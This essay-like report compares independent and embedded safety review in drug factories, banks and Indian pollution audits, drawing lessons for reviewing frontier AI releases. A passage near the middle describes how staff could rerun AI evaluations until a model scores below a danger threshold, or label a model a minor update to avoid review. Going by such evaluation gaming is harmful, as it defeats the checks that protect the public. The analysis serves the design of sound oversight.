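Managers at one Florida factory got round the quality unit by downgrading a problem. The FDA's *Wittman Pharma, Inc* (2024) describes an investigation into discoloured tablets. Senior managers changed the problem's classification from "moderate" to "minor", and the firm's own procedures did not require an investigation of minor problems. The firm disposed of the tablets and closed the case without finding the cause. Because the quality unit's judgement did not count for minor problems, the managers did not have to overturn a rejection.

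The same firm also shipped drugs before testing them, which its written procedures prohibited. Units of one batch left for a customer on 19 July 2023. Staff took samples for microbial testing on 10 August, and the quality unit approved the test sheet on 23 August. By then the units had been gone for five weeks, and the review could change very little. The FDA blamed the quality unit for approving drugs without complete testing, so the reviewers themselves were partly at fault.

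Some firms prepare the approval in advance. *Warning Letter of the Week* (Chemjobber, 2019) quotes an FDA letter to Enprani, a South Korean company whose batch records were pre-printed as "approved", with test results marked as within specification before anyone had recorded the values. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* reports that inspectors at a Chinese maker of active ingredients found sticky notes in the batch records on which the quality department told operators to enter missing manufacturing data. The notes suggest that the reviewers saw their job as completing the file. Their employer may well have rewarded them for that, since it is easier to check that a file is complete than that someone has read it carefully.

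Even a genuine rejection can fail if the warehouse doesn't enforce it. Wisconsin Pharmacal filled one batch of a spray from several vessels, and its quality unit rejected everything filled from one vessel after it failed a composition test. The company still distributed about half of the rejected product, according to the FDA's letter *Wisconsin Pharmacal Company, LLC* (2025). The company blamed a faulty scanning procedure, and the letter contains no evidence that anyone meant to overrule the reviewers.

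In November 2024, Wisconsin Pharmacal's laboratory also found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections, in a batch of cream. Staff tested again, found nothing and released the batch without a thorough investigation. They reasoned that the bacterium is common on human skin and had probably come from the person doing the test. They may have been right, but contamination is often uneven, so a clean second sample does not prove that the rest of the batch is clean. A firm that retests until a product passes can ignore failing results without changing its specification.

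The most serious of these cases involved K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a Californian maker of sterile non-prescription drugs. To check that a filling line keeps microbes out, staff run it with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug and see whether anything grows. The FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026) records that the line failed this test on 21 June, 4 September and 4 November 2024, and that the company kept making and releasing drugs. The company began a recall on 18 February 2026, five days after inspectors finished their visit and 15 months after the third failure. The FDA had already sent it a warning letter in 2023 about similar violations and held a regulatory meeting with it in January 2025.

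The agency concluded from this history that K.C.'s quality unit "is not able to fully exercise its authority", and told the company to give the unit proper authority and sufficient resources. It is unclear from the letter who decided to continue after the failed tests, or whether anyone in the quality unit objected. But the letter does show that a legal veto and a previous warning did not stop releases from a line with a known problem.

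It is harder to tell from the letters whether quality units had too few staff. The FDA also told Wisconsin Pharmacal to give its unit enough authority and resources, but it did not compare the number of reviewers with the number of batches at either company. The missed tests and late investigations at K.C. are equally consistent with an overstretched unit and a badly managed one.

Parts of the K.C. letter support the case for embedded review. Workers were supposed to reach into the sterile area through a barrier without opening it. Taller workers could, but shorter ones opened the barrier for difficult tasks, which risked contaminating the product. The FDA criticised the company for not considering a change to the line's design. Nobody can fix that fault by reading batch records at the end, but an engineer who had watched people of different heights use the equipment might have spotted it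 before production began.

### Documents that an AI wrote

In April 2026 the FDA applied the quality-unit rule to the use of AI. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan firm that made homeopathic remedies, had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) treats the firm's failure to review these documents as a violation of section 211.22(c). Inspectors also pointed out that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires. The firm replied that the AI agent had not mentioned the requirement.

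The firm had also released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records, and inspectors found insects and filth in the building. These problems were more serious than its use of software. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) notes that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, and the agency gave AI its own section. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear the AI's output.

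Purolea's case is relevant to any company that lets AI draft the standards it will use to judge a product. Checking a batch carefully gives the company very little protection if no competent person has read the specification. Approving the standard needs as much attention as approving the batch, and it is easier to neglect because no customer is waiting for it.

Most of the firms in these letters were small, but large ones have similar problems. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in June, in *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*, that the FDA had found failures by the quality unit at Genzyme Ireland, which makes injectable biological medicines and belongs to the multinational Sanofi.

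### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was one of India's largest drug companies and sold cheap generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. Every factory that supplied the American market had to have a quality unit, including Ranbaxy's. In 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how reliable the company's data were. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Fortune* in 2013 that Thakur's team had found fabricated data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries.

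Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board that autumn and soon resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA. A direct line to the directors is one of the seven features used in this comparison to judge safety review. In this case the directors had heard the bad news from a senior executive with evidence, and the company still carried on as before.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in early 2006, and the agency sent a warning letter in June. In September 2008 it sent two more and blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs. At that point the agency said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy had shipped defective products. The legal definition of adulteration allowed it to act on evidence of how the factories worked, without first proving harm.

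In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a court-supervised settlement that required it to hire outside experts to review its factories and to set up a separate office to check the reliability of its data. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three were for breaking drug law, including by selling adulterated drugs, and four were for making false statements to the FDA. Prosecutors did not charge any executives. The company agreed to pay 500 million dollars, of which 150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and 350 million settled civil claims. Thakur received about 48 million dollars as a whistleblower.

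The admissions concerned the records that a quality unit depends on. To find out how long a drug keeps, a firm stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. Other tests should have been months apart, but it had run them on the same day or within a few days of each other. It had also kept samples in a refrigerator before testing them, which made the drugs look more stable than they might have been in a patient's cupboard. A reviewer reading the file would have seen a complete set of results at the right intervals.

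The guilty plea came almost eight years after Thakur's letter. The penalty was large, but a manager in 2005 with a quarterly target could reasonably have expected to be in another job by then. The plea also didn't end the practice immediately. In January 2014 the FDA barred Ranbaxy's factory at Toansa from supplying the American market, after inspectors found staff retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results and leaving the failures out of their reports.

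The Ranbaxy case is strong evidence against relying on the veto and the board alone. Inspectors, an import ban and a court eventually forced changes that the company's own structure had not, and this outside enforcement depended on an employee who was willing to leave and report what he knew. The case is weaker evidence about the merits of an independent unit, because an embedded reviewer would also have been deceived by fabrication on this scale, or drawn into it.

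### What the inspection record leaves out

Warning letters go to firms that failed, so they cannot show how often quality units fail in general. If 23 of 42 letters cite the quality unit, that 55% covers only firms in serious trouble, not the thousands that received no letter. The FDA listed 5,953 manufacturing sites at the end of fiscal 2025 and carried out 1,248 of the relevant inspections that year. Of these and 61 inspections by foreign partners, 18% ended in the most serious grade, 60% in a request for voluntary correction and 22% with no action needed. Even the 18% is not a rate for all factories, because the agency first inspects sites where it expects problems.

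The letters also omit quality units' successes. When a unit rejects a contaminated batch and the firm destroys it, the public normally doesn't find out. A factory whose reviewers stop ten bad batches a year and miss one may receive a letter about the one they missed. The public normally doesn't learn about rejections of sound batches either, though these would show the downside of the veto.

Some evidence about the drugs themselves is reassuring. In 2025 the FDA tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 sites for diethylene glycol and a related poison, and none exceeded the safety limit. But the survey covered only two contaminants, and the results may be due as much to honest suppliers or cautious executives as to quality units.

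Every drug maker that sells in the United States must have a quality unit, so researchers cannot compare factories that have one with otherwise similar factories that rely on embedded reviewers. The inspection record therefore cannot show that independence makes drugs safer, but it can show which parts of the arrangement tend to fail. Banks vary more in how they organise the same kind of work, so they are better suited to statistical comparison.

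### From batches to models

The reviewer of the cough syrup had a specification written before production began and validated laboratory methods, meaning that chemists had shown the methods measure what they are supposed to. If the syrup contained too little of its active ingredient, the production manager could not easily dismiss the result as a matter of opinion. A frontier AI model has neither a complete specification nor validated tests for its most dangerous abilities.

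Carpenter and Ezell make a related point about the approval of new drugs, which is separate from batch release. Regulators can assess a new drug partly because they know most of what might go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and have good statistical methods for estimating its likelihood. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with frontier AI, even the regulated product is hard to define, and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, though better tests could improve the fit.

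In the drug industry, the FDA, an outside body, decides whether a new medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and the factory's quality unit then decides whether each batch matches what the FDA approved. An AI company's reviewers usually face both questions together. Releasing a new frontier model is much closer to the FDA's decision, but people inside the company normally make the final decision. The quality unit's record is therefore weak evidence of whether an internal reviewer can be trusted to judge a novel and ambiguous danger while colleagues wait to launch.

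Refusals are also much less expensive in a drug factory, where rejecting one batch wastes some ingredients and a few days. Drug reviewers and their managers can get used to refusals in small cases. An AI reviewer has few releases to practise on, and the first real refusal may be the most expensive decision anyone in the company makes that year.

Much of the drug industry's routine review could transfer to AI, because part of any model release is checking that the company did what it said it would do. A reviewer can verify that staff completed the required tests, that they tested the version being released and not an earlier snapshot, and that they set the pass marks before seeing the results. None of these checks requires agreement about how dangerous the model is. An AI company could also adopt the drug industry's default and keep a model unavailable until the reviewer has signed a complete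 file. The closest thing in AI to a drug batch is a small update to an existing model, with a known purpose and a stable set of tests.

The failures carry over to AI companies even more readily. Staff could rerun an evaluation with slightly different settings until the model scores below a danger threshold, much as Wisconsin Pharmacal relied on a second sample of its cream. A company could guard against this by requiring an explanation for every discarded result and keeping the original result on file. Managers could also describe a new model as a minor update that needs no full review, as Wittman's managers did with their discoloured tablets. A company that gives its safety reviewers a veto should therefore also let them decide which releases the veto covers.

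## Banks: statistical studies and a field experiment on independence

American banks have differed much more than drug factories in how they treat their internal reviewers. In the mid-1990s most of the largest banks had no chief risk officer. Ten years later nearly all did, and some paid that person as one of their five top executives. In most comparisons, banks with a strong risk function, such as a powerful chief risk officer, came to less harm, but the banks compared had chosen their own arrangements. A study of banks that had to comply with a new law found no effect.

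### What supervisors require

Bank supervisors divide risk control into three lines of defence. At a bank that sells mortgages, the first line is the lending department, which takes risks and is supposed to manage them, for example by checking borrowers' incomes. The second is the independent risk function under the chief risk officer, which sets limits and estimates how much the whole bank could lose. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. An AI company's embedded reviewers would belong to the first line and an independent unit to the second, so supervisors in effect ask banks for both kinds of review.

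The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, published principles for bank governance in 2015. Under these principles, a chief risk officer should have enough standing to influence decisions, no responsibility for a business that earns revenue, and access to any information the job requires. The officer should be able to meet the board without other executives present. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and the bank should disclose a dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to remove a difficult risk officer would then have to justify it to people outside management.

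In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has more detailed standards for the largest ones, those with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. The standards grew out of a "heightened expectations" programme that the OCC began in 2010 and turned into formal guidelines in 2014, as appendix D to 12 CFR part 30 (OCC, 2025). No executive from a business line may oversee the risk function. Its head has unrestricted access to the board, and the board or its risk committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay. The risk function must also tell the board about significant cases in which its view of a risk differs from the chief executive's.

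These standards cover appointment, pay and removal, which the drug rules leave to the company. The drug rules' main strength is the veto they require, but neither the OCC nor the Basel Committee requires a bank to let its risk officer veto a loan or a trade. Risk officers mostly work through limits on how much of a given risk a department may take, and a dispute over a limit can go to the chief executive and the board.

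In December 2025 the OCC proposed applying its standards to far fewer banks by raising the threshold from 50 billion to 700 billion dollars. It would keep the power to cover a smaller bank that is highly complex or unusually risky. According to KPMG, the agency expects the number of covered banks to fall from 38 to 8. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* reports a fall from 31 organisations to five. The counts presumably differ because one group can own several banks. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and the old threshold stays in force until the OCC adopts a final rule.

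In a separate change that is already final, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told their examiners on 27 August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. A risk officer's access to the board is a matter of process until the bank loses money, so an examiner who sees managers pushing a risk officer aside may find it harder to object before then. Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026) concludes that the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk.

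### Measuring a risk officer's power

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, is the most detailed study of bank risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. (Their 2010 working paper used 74 companies.) They read annual reports and regulatory filings by hand and recorded six features of each company for every year from 1994 to 2009.

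| Feature | Average across all companies and years |
|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
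| The risk committee met more often than the average that year | 44% |

They then combined the six features into a single score, the Risk Management Index, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the features that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. A company scores highly if it has several features that tend to occur together. The researchers didn't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights reflect how often the features go together, not how much each one reduces risk.

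The pay figures are partly guesses, because listed companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. That probably overstates the importance of many poorly paid risk officers, which would make it harder to find an effect.

The average score rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer at the start, but all did by 2008. Just before the financial crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup scored 0.48. Wachovia scored 0.83, which was above average, but still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo during the crisis.

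The index covers only some of the features that matter for a reviewer at an AI company. It measures the risk officer's rank and pay and how attentive the board is, but not whether managers can remove the officer, what consequences they face for overriding the officer, or whether a trade goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

### Tail risk and the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly wanted to know whether strong risk functions reduce tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. For each bank and year, they took the 5% of trading days on which its shares did worst, about 12 or 13 days, and averaged the falls. The average across the sample was 4.7%. A bank can look safe on ordinary days and still have high tail risk. For instance, a bank that earns a steady fee for insuring others against a housing crash will report good profits until house prices collapse. Annual bonuses give traders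 and executives a reason to like such business, and a risk officer is supposed to restrain them.

The researchers averaged each company's score for 2005 and 2006 and compared it with the company's results in 2007 and 2008. A company that scored one standard deviation higher than another (a common measure of spread) had about 11% lower tail risk and a smaller proportion of bad loans. Its annual stock return was 42% higher and its return on assets 89% higher, though bank profits were so low in those years that a small gain could be a large percentage. Ellul and Yerramilli urged great caution about the sizes of these differences because the comparison could not account for unrecorded differences between the companies.

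Some of the crisis results also changed between the two versions of the paper. In 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that companies with strong risk functions held fewer private mortgage-backed securities, the bundles of home loans at the centre of the crisis, and traded fewer derivatives. They found no significant difference in profits or stock returns. In the later version, the differences in profits and returns were significant, but the difference in mortgage securities no longer was once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionate number held by the very largest banks. The two versions used somewhat different indexes and controls. In both, companies with strong risk functions had fewer bad loans and lower risk on at least one measure, so these are the crisis results that deserve the most trust. The loss of the mortgage securities result matters because it would have been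 the closest thing to direct evidence that risk officers had stopped something.

### Sixteen years of data

A strong risk function might help only in a crisis, so Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 1995 to 2010. They compared each company's score in one year with its tail risk in the next, controlling for size, profitability, capital, types of business and other characteristics. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score went with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%. Reductions of this size would lower the sample's average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

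The effect is modest, and in the raw data the correlation between the score and tail risk is close to zero. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with large derivatives businesses, or with chief executives whose pay rose with share-price volatility, tended to have stronger risk functions. These companies had more risk to control, so a simple comparison hides any benefit from the risk function. Similarly, if the developers of the most dangerous AI models also employed the most safety reviewers, a count of incidents per company would make the reviewers look ineffective.

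Strong risk functions did not obviously cost the banks money. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a 16% higher return on assets, which would raise the average from 1.07% to about 1.24%. Companies with high scores had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. A chief executive who watched the share price would therefore have seen no benefit from a powerful risk officer until the crisis had begun and it was too late to appoint one.

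### Pay, rank and the line to the board

An AI company would want to know which of the six features accounted for the results. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of the risk officer's power, measured by relative pay, from that of the quality of the board's oversight. In the later version of the paper, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. In the earlier version, the officer's pay predicted lower risk during the crisis and board oversight did not. When the later version compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither was significant on its own. The combined index seems to capture something real, but the data are too limited to show whether a company should focus on a stronger risk officer or a more attentive board.

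Ellul and Yerramilli describe a 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, which looked at a single feature, the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Where that share was larger, borrowers defaulted less often on the lender's mortgages. Defaults are closer than share prices to what an AI reviewer cares about, since somebody at the lender approved each mortgage. But high pay may give a risk manager authority in an argument, attract a more capable person, or just show that the directors already cared about bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli's own measure of pay leaves out shares and options, so they cannot use it to test Landier and colleagues' warning about rewarding risk managers for successful trades.

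*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as the independence of the directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. Independent directors may be of little use if they hear about risks only from the chief executive. The study supports giving safety reviewers a direct line to the board, though it measured the banks' financial performance and not whether risk officers won disputes.

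Public documents also give patchy evidence on reporting lines. In their working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether each company's main management-level risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive, but found no information in over a quarter of cases. They therefore left this feature out of their main index, though an alternative index that included it gave similar results.

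### Cautious banks

The same objection applies to all of these comparisons. A cautious bank takes fewer risks and is also more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, so it may do well in a crisis because of its caution rather than because of the officer.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, whose shares fall by 3% on a bad day, and 50 aggressive ones, whose shares fall by 6%. Risk officers have no effect on either figure. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones appoint a powerful risk officer, the average fall is 3.6% at banks with such an officer and 5.4% at the others. A researcher comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that powerful risk officers reduce losses by a third.

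Ellul and Yerramilli took the objection seriously, and one of their own tests supports it. In 1998 a financial crisis in Russia caused heavy losses at some American banks. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions than others over the following eleven years, and showed no sign of catching up. If banks chose their risk functions to match their dangers, those that suffered most should have strengthened theirs most. The result suggests instead that banks have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, which shape both their business and their treatment of risk officers.

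Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out an unchanging culture as the reason its risk fell in the years after its score rose. But a change in the bank's attitude to risk could still explain both. For example, a new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year.

To deal with that, the researchers looked for something unrelated to a bank's own attitudes that might have strengthened its risk function. They used the average increase in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, when scores rose across the industry, to predict each bank's later score. Higher predicted scores went with lower risk, both in the crisis and over 2001 to 2010. The method assumes that what similar banks did in 1998–2000 affected a bank's later risk only through its risk function. That is plausible but hard to prove, since banks of similar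 size may share customers, lines of business and supervisors. The prediction was also fairly weak for the longer period, with a test statistic of 9.2 where researchers usually look for at least 10.

The researchers ran a further test that allowed for each bank's risk in the previous two years, and the result held. They reasonably concluded that changing attitudes could not entirely explain their findings, but conceded that it is very difficult to separate the effect of a risk function from the attitudes that produced it. The studies of risk managers' pay and of the reporting line are more open to this objection, because they also compare banks that had chosen their own arrangements, and they cover shorter periods.

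### When the law required a risk officer

A law that forces banks to appoint reviewers is a better test, because it also covers banks that would not have chosen to appoint them. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's 2010 response to the crisis, required bank holding companies with more than 10 billion dollars in assets to have a risk committee of the board. Those with more than 50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Apparently nobody had shown beforehand, in theory or with data, that a compulsory risk committee would make banks safer.

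Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, tested the two requirements in two ways. They compared the change in risk at banks that had to adopt a committee or officer with the change at banks that did not have to. They also compared banks just above an asset threshold with banks just below it. A bank with 10.5 billion dollars in assets is much like one with 9.5 billion, but the law required only the larger one to have a risk committee, so a difference in risk between them would probably be due to the requirement. They found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk.

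In their 2019 working paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of these two requirements. Other stricter rules, a recovering economy or the memory of the crisis could all have contributed. A before-and-after comparison of only the banks with new risk officers might have made the officers appear responsible for the whole improvement.

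This is the most serious evidence against expecting much from an independent reviewer, but it has gaps. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) explained that too few banks had between 20 and 80 billion dollars in assets to compare those on either side of the 50-billion-dollar threshold, so the finding about risk officers rests on one method, not two. The result also applies to banks near the thresholds, which were far smaller than JPMorgan or Citigroup. Ellul and Yerramilli's working paper had found that strong risk functions reduced risk more at the largest tenth of companies. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a university summary from Drexel LeBow, concludes that requiring a committee and an officer does not make firms less risky, which is more than the data support.

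The findings may also depend on how risk is measured. Case Western Reserve University reported that standard measures, such as the volatility of a bank's shares, showed little or no reduction in risk, while a less common one, the expected frequency of default, did respond to increased risk-taking. A committee may also be useful even if the total risk stays about the same, because directors who understand the bank's risks better may drop some bad ones and accept more good ones. That would be a poor defence for an AI company if the risks fell on the public.

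The two sets of findings can both be true, because the law required banks to have a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how important the officer was. By 2006 some 96% of their companies already had one, so having the post could explain very little of what happened in the crisis. They also mention that banks may appoint risk managers without real power merely to satisfy supervisors, and a bank that creates the post only because it must has reason to do this. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a legislature can create formal authority much more easily than real authority. A government that ordered every AI company to appoint a chief safety officer might get similar results.

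Congress has since narrowed the requirement. A 2018 law raised the threshold for a compulsory risk committee from 10 billion to 50 billion dollars.

### A safer bank and a stopped release

Even if strong risk functions do make banks safer, a safety reviewer with the same standing might not be able to stop the release of an AI model. A risk officer who worries about mortgage bonds can persuade the bank to sell a third of them, buy insurance on the rest, or charge borrowers more. Each of these compromises lowers the bank's risk a little, and the studies measure the combined effect of thousands of them. A reviewer of a frontier model has some intermediate options, such as limited access or stronger safeguards, but may still have to win a single argument in the week of a release. A 5% to 13% reduction in losses on bad days is worthwhile for a bank, but it is very little evidence of how likely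 a reviewer is to win that argument.

None of the bank studies observed a risk officer refusing a deal. A risk officer who had blocked a dozen deals would get the same score on the Risk Management Index as one who had never been asked about any. Strong risk officers may also reduce risk mainly by deterring bad proposals, as in Landier and colleagues' model, but that depends on traders being able to choose a safer asset with a similar return. A team that has finished training an expensive AI model has no safer one to release instead.

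The bank studies also measure harm by tail risk and stock returns, which reflect shareholders' losses. Bank failures hurt depositors, taxpayers and borrowers too, and much of that damage never shows up in the bank's share price. The gap between shareholders' losses and total harm could be far wider if an AI model helped someone carry out an attack. A reviewer who protected the company's value but approved a release that was bad for everyone else would count as a success by these measures.

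### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

No bank has let researchers assign its risk officers at random, but researchers ran a similar experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer. The fee was often less than the cost of proper measurements.

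Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants and changed the audit rules for about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in this group, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff also made follow-up visits, known as back-checks, to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

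Because the new rules applied to a random selection of plants, cautious and reckless owners should have been about equally common in both groups. The main objection to the bank studies therefore does not apply here, and any later difference between the two groups would almost certainly be due to the new rules.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter (the dust and soot in a plant's smoke), while back-checks found 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old system had led competent auditors to report falsely, and that replacing them would have achieved little.

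Duflo and colleagues also found that plants under the new rules cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The auditors had no power to close a plant or order it to clean up. They could only report truthfully to a regulator that had those powers. A reviewer without a veto can evidently have a considerable effect if the party under review does not control the reviewer's income and somebody with authority reads the reports. An AI company's safety reviewers are unlikely to have the same effect if their reports go only to the executives who want the launch.

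The figures for particulate matter also provide a rare but rough estimate of how often dependent reviewers give way. If every unreported violation counts as giving way, auditors under the old system did so in 52 of 59 cases, or almost nine times in ten. Some of them may never have taken the measurements, which is a different failing from hiding the results. In the invented example of 100 AI releases, independent review became safer once embedded reviewers gave way more than a third of the time. The rate at an AI company is probably much lower than the auditors' rate, because a salaried safety engineer has more to lose from dishonesty than a cheap contractor does and often cares about the product's safety.

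The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the accuracy bonus. A company that copied only the central pool, by paying safety reviewers from a budget that the board controls, might get a much smaller benefit. But it could copy the rest fairly easily. It could assign reviewers to products at random. It could also have a second team rerun a random sample of safety tests before each release, which is easier than sending an engineer to remeasure a factory's emissions.

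Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the law limits smoke emissions and a second measurement can show whether the first was reported honestly. A second team could likewise confirm an AI model's reported score, but it could not confirm that the test itself was valid.

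## Case reports from banks and an aircraft maker

Official inquiries can describe the individual disputes that the bank statistics left out, because investigators can read internal emails and question the people who wrote them. In the failures described here, executives tended to replace the reviewer, raise the limit the reviewer was watching, or adopt a new measurement that showed less risk. They seldom overruled a reviewer outright.

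### HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, failed in October 2008 and needed a large public rescue. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) is an account of the failure by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. On paper the bank had a mixed model. Each division had its own risk staff, and a central department, Group Risk, oversaw them.

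Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk in January 2004 and reported to a senior executive, Mike Ellis. His main dispute was with the Retail division, where he found a "cultural indisposition to challenge". On 8 November 2004 he learned he was being made redundant. The bank created a more senior post, group risk director, and gave it to Jo Dawson, who had a background in sales. Moore told the regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for doing his job well. He also said Dawson was unfit for the new post.

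HBOS hired its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people and concluded that Moore's poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor in his removal. It found no evidence that he was removed for doing his job too well. The FCA and PRA later judged the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of 2005, partly because Moore was a former KPMG partner. However, they considered its work comprehensive. Crosby had complained at the time that KPMG interviewed too many people for too long.

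KPMG's finding is closer to Moore's allegation than it looks, because a reviewer who challenges a sales division will probably have worse relationships with its managers than one who does not. A company that judges reviewers by those relationships will remove some of them for doing their jobs, even if nobody intends it. KPMG also gave weight to the opinions of the non-executive directors, who were so critical of Moore that KPMG thought the case against him largely incontestable. Because those directors sat on the board, a direct line to it would have been of little use to him by then.

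The evidence from 2004 is weaker than Moore's reputation for having foreseen the bank's collapse suggests. He told the FSA that December that he had good relations with every division except Retail. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) summarises a parliamentary commission's estimate that losses in three of the other divisions, Corporate, International and Treasury, would have been enough to make HBOS insolvent. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports Moore's later, broader evidence to the same commission, in which he described a "threatening" culture where executives ignored his warnings about stability. He also said the reporting lines created a conflict of interest, because the executives who heard his concerns were responsible for growth.

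The stronger evidence is what happened to Group Risk after he left. HBOS had three group risk directors in three years. None was a risk specialist, and none stayed longer than 18 months. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson needed to succeed in the post so that she could use it as a "launch pad" for a more senior one. Anyone with that ambition would need the goodwill of the executives they were supposed to restrain. Dawson later said that Group Risk had no veto over any decision and that its role "was not an authority, it was an influence".

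Angela Smith, who was in charge of financial and operational risk, warned the FSA in March 2005 that senior managers placed little weight on better risk management. FSA staff noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone. They raised the concern internally but did no significant investigation. Smith left later that year. By then the bank had lost its three most senior risk specialists.

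Group Risk had few chances to stop anything in the lending process. It checked a sample of loans after the bank had approved them, and tested only whether staff had followed the approval process. The heads of the Corporate and International divisions signed off large loans in each other's division. When lending to an industry reached its limit, a committee typically raised the limit. The directors' monthly information pack came from the investor relations team, which saw it as an early chance to present the bank's growth story. In September 2005 FSA staff told Dawson that a key test of Group Risk was whether it could get the divisions to stop doing things, and it could rarely do that in the Corporate division.

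The risk staff embedded in HBOS's divisions did no better. They earned more when their division performed well, and the FCA and PRA concluded that they had become too close to its targets. HBOS is poor evidence for choosing embedded review over an independent unit, because its risk staff lacked power both in the divisions and outside them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The bank's chief risk officer should have been the main internal critic of this strategy, but the post was vacant for much of 2022, a gap the broadcaster VOA puts at roughly a year, during a period of growth. The bank tied executives' pay to short-term profits and the share price, with no incentive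 linked to risk management.

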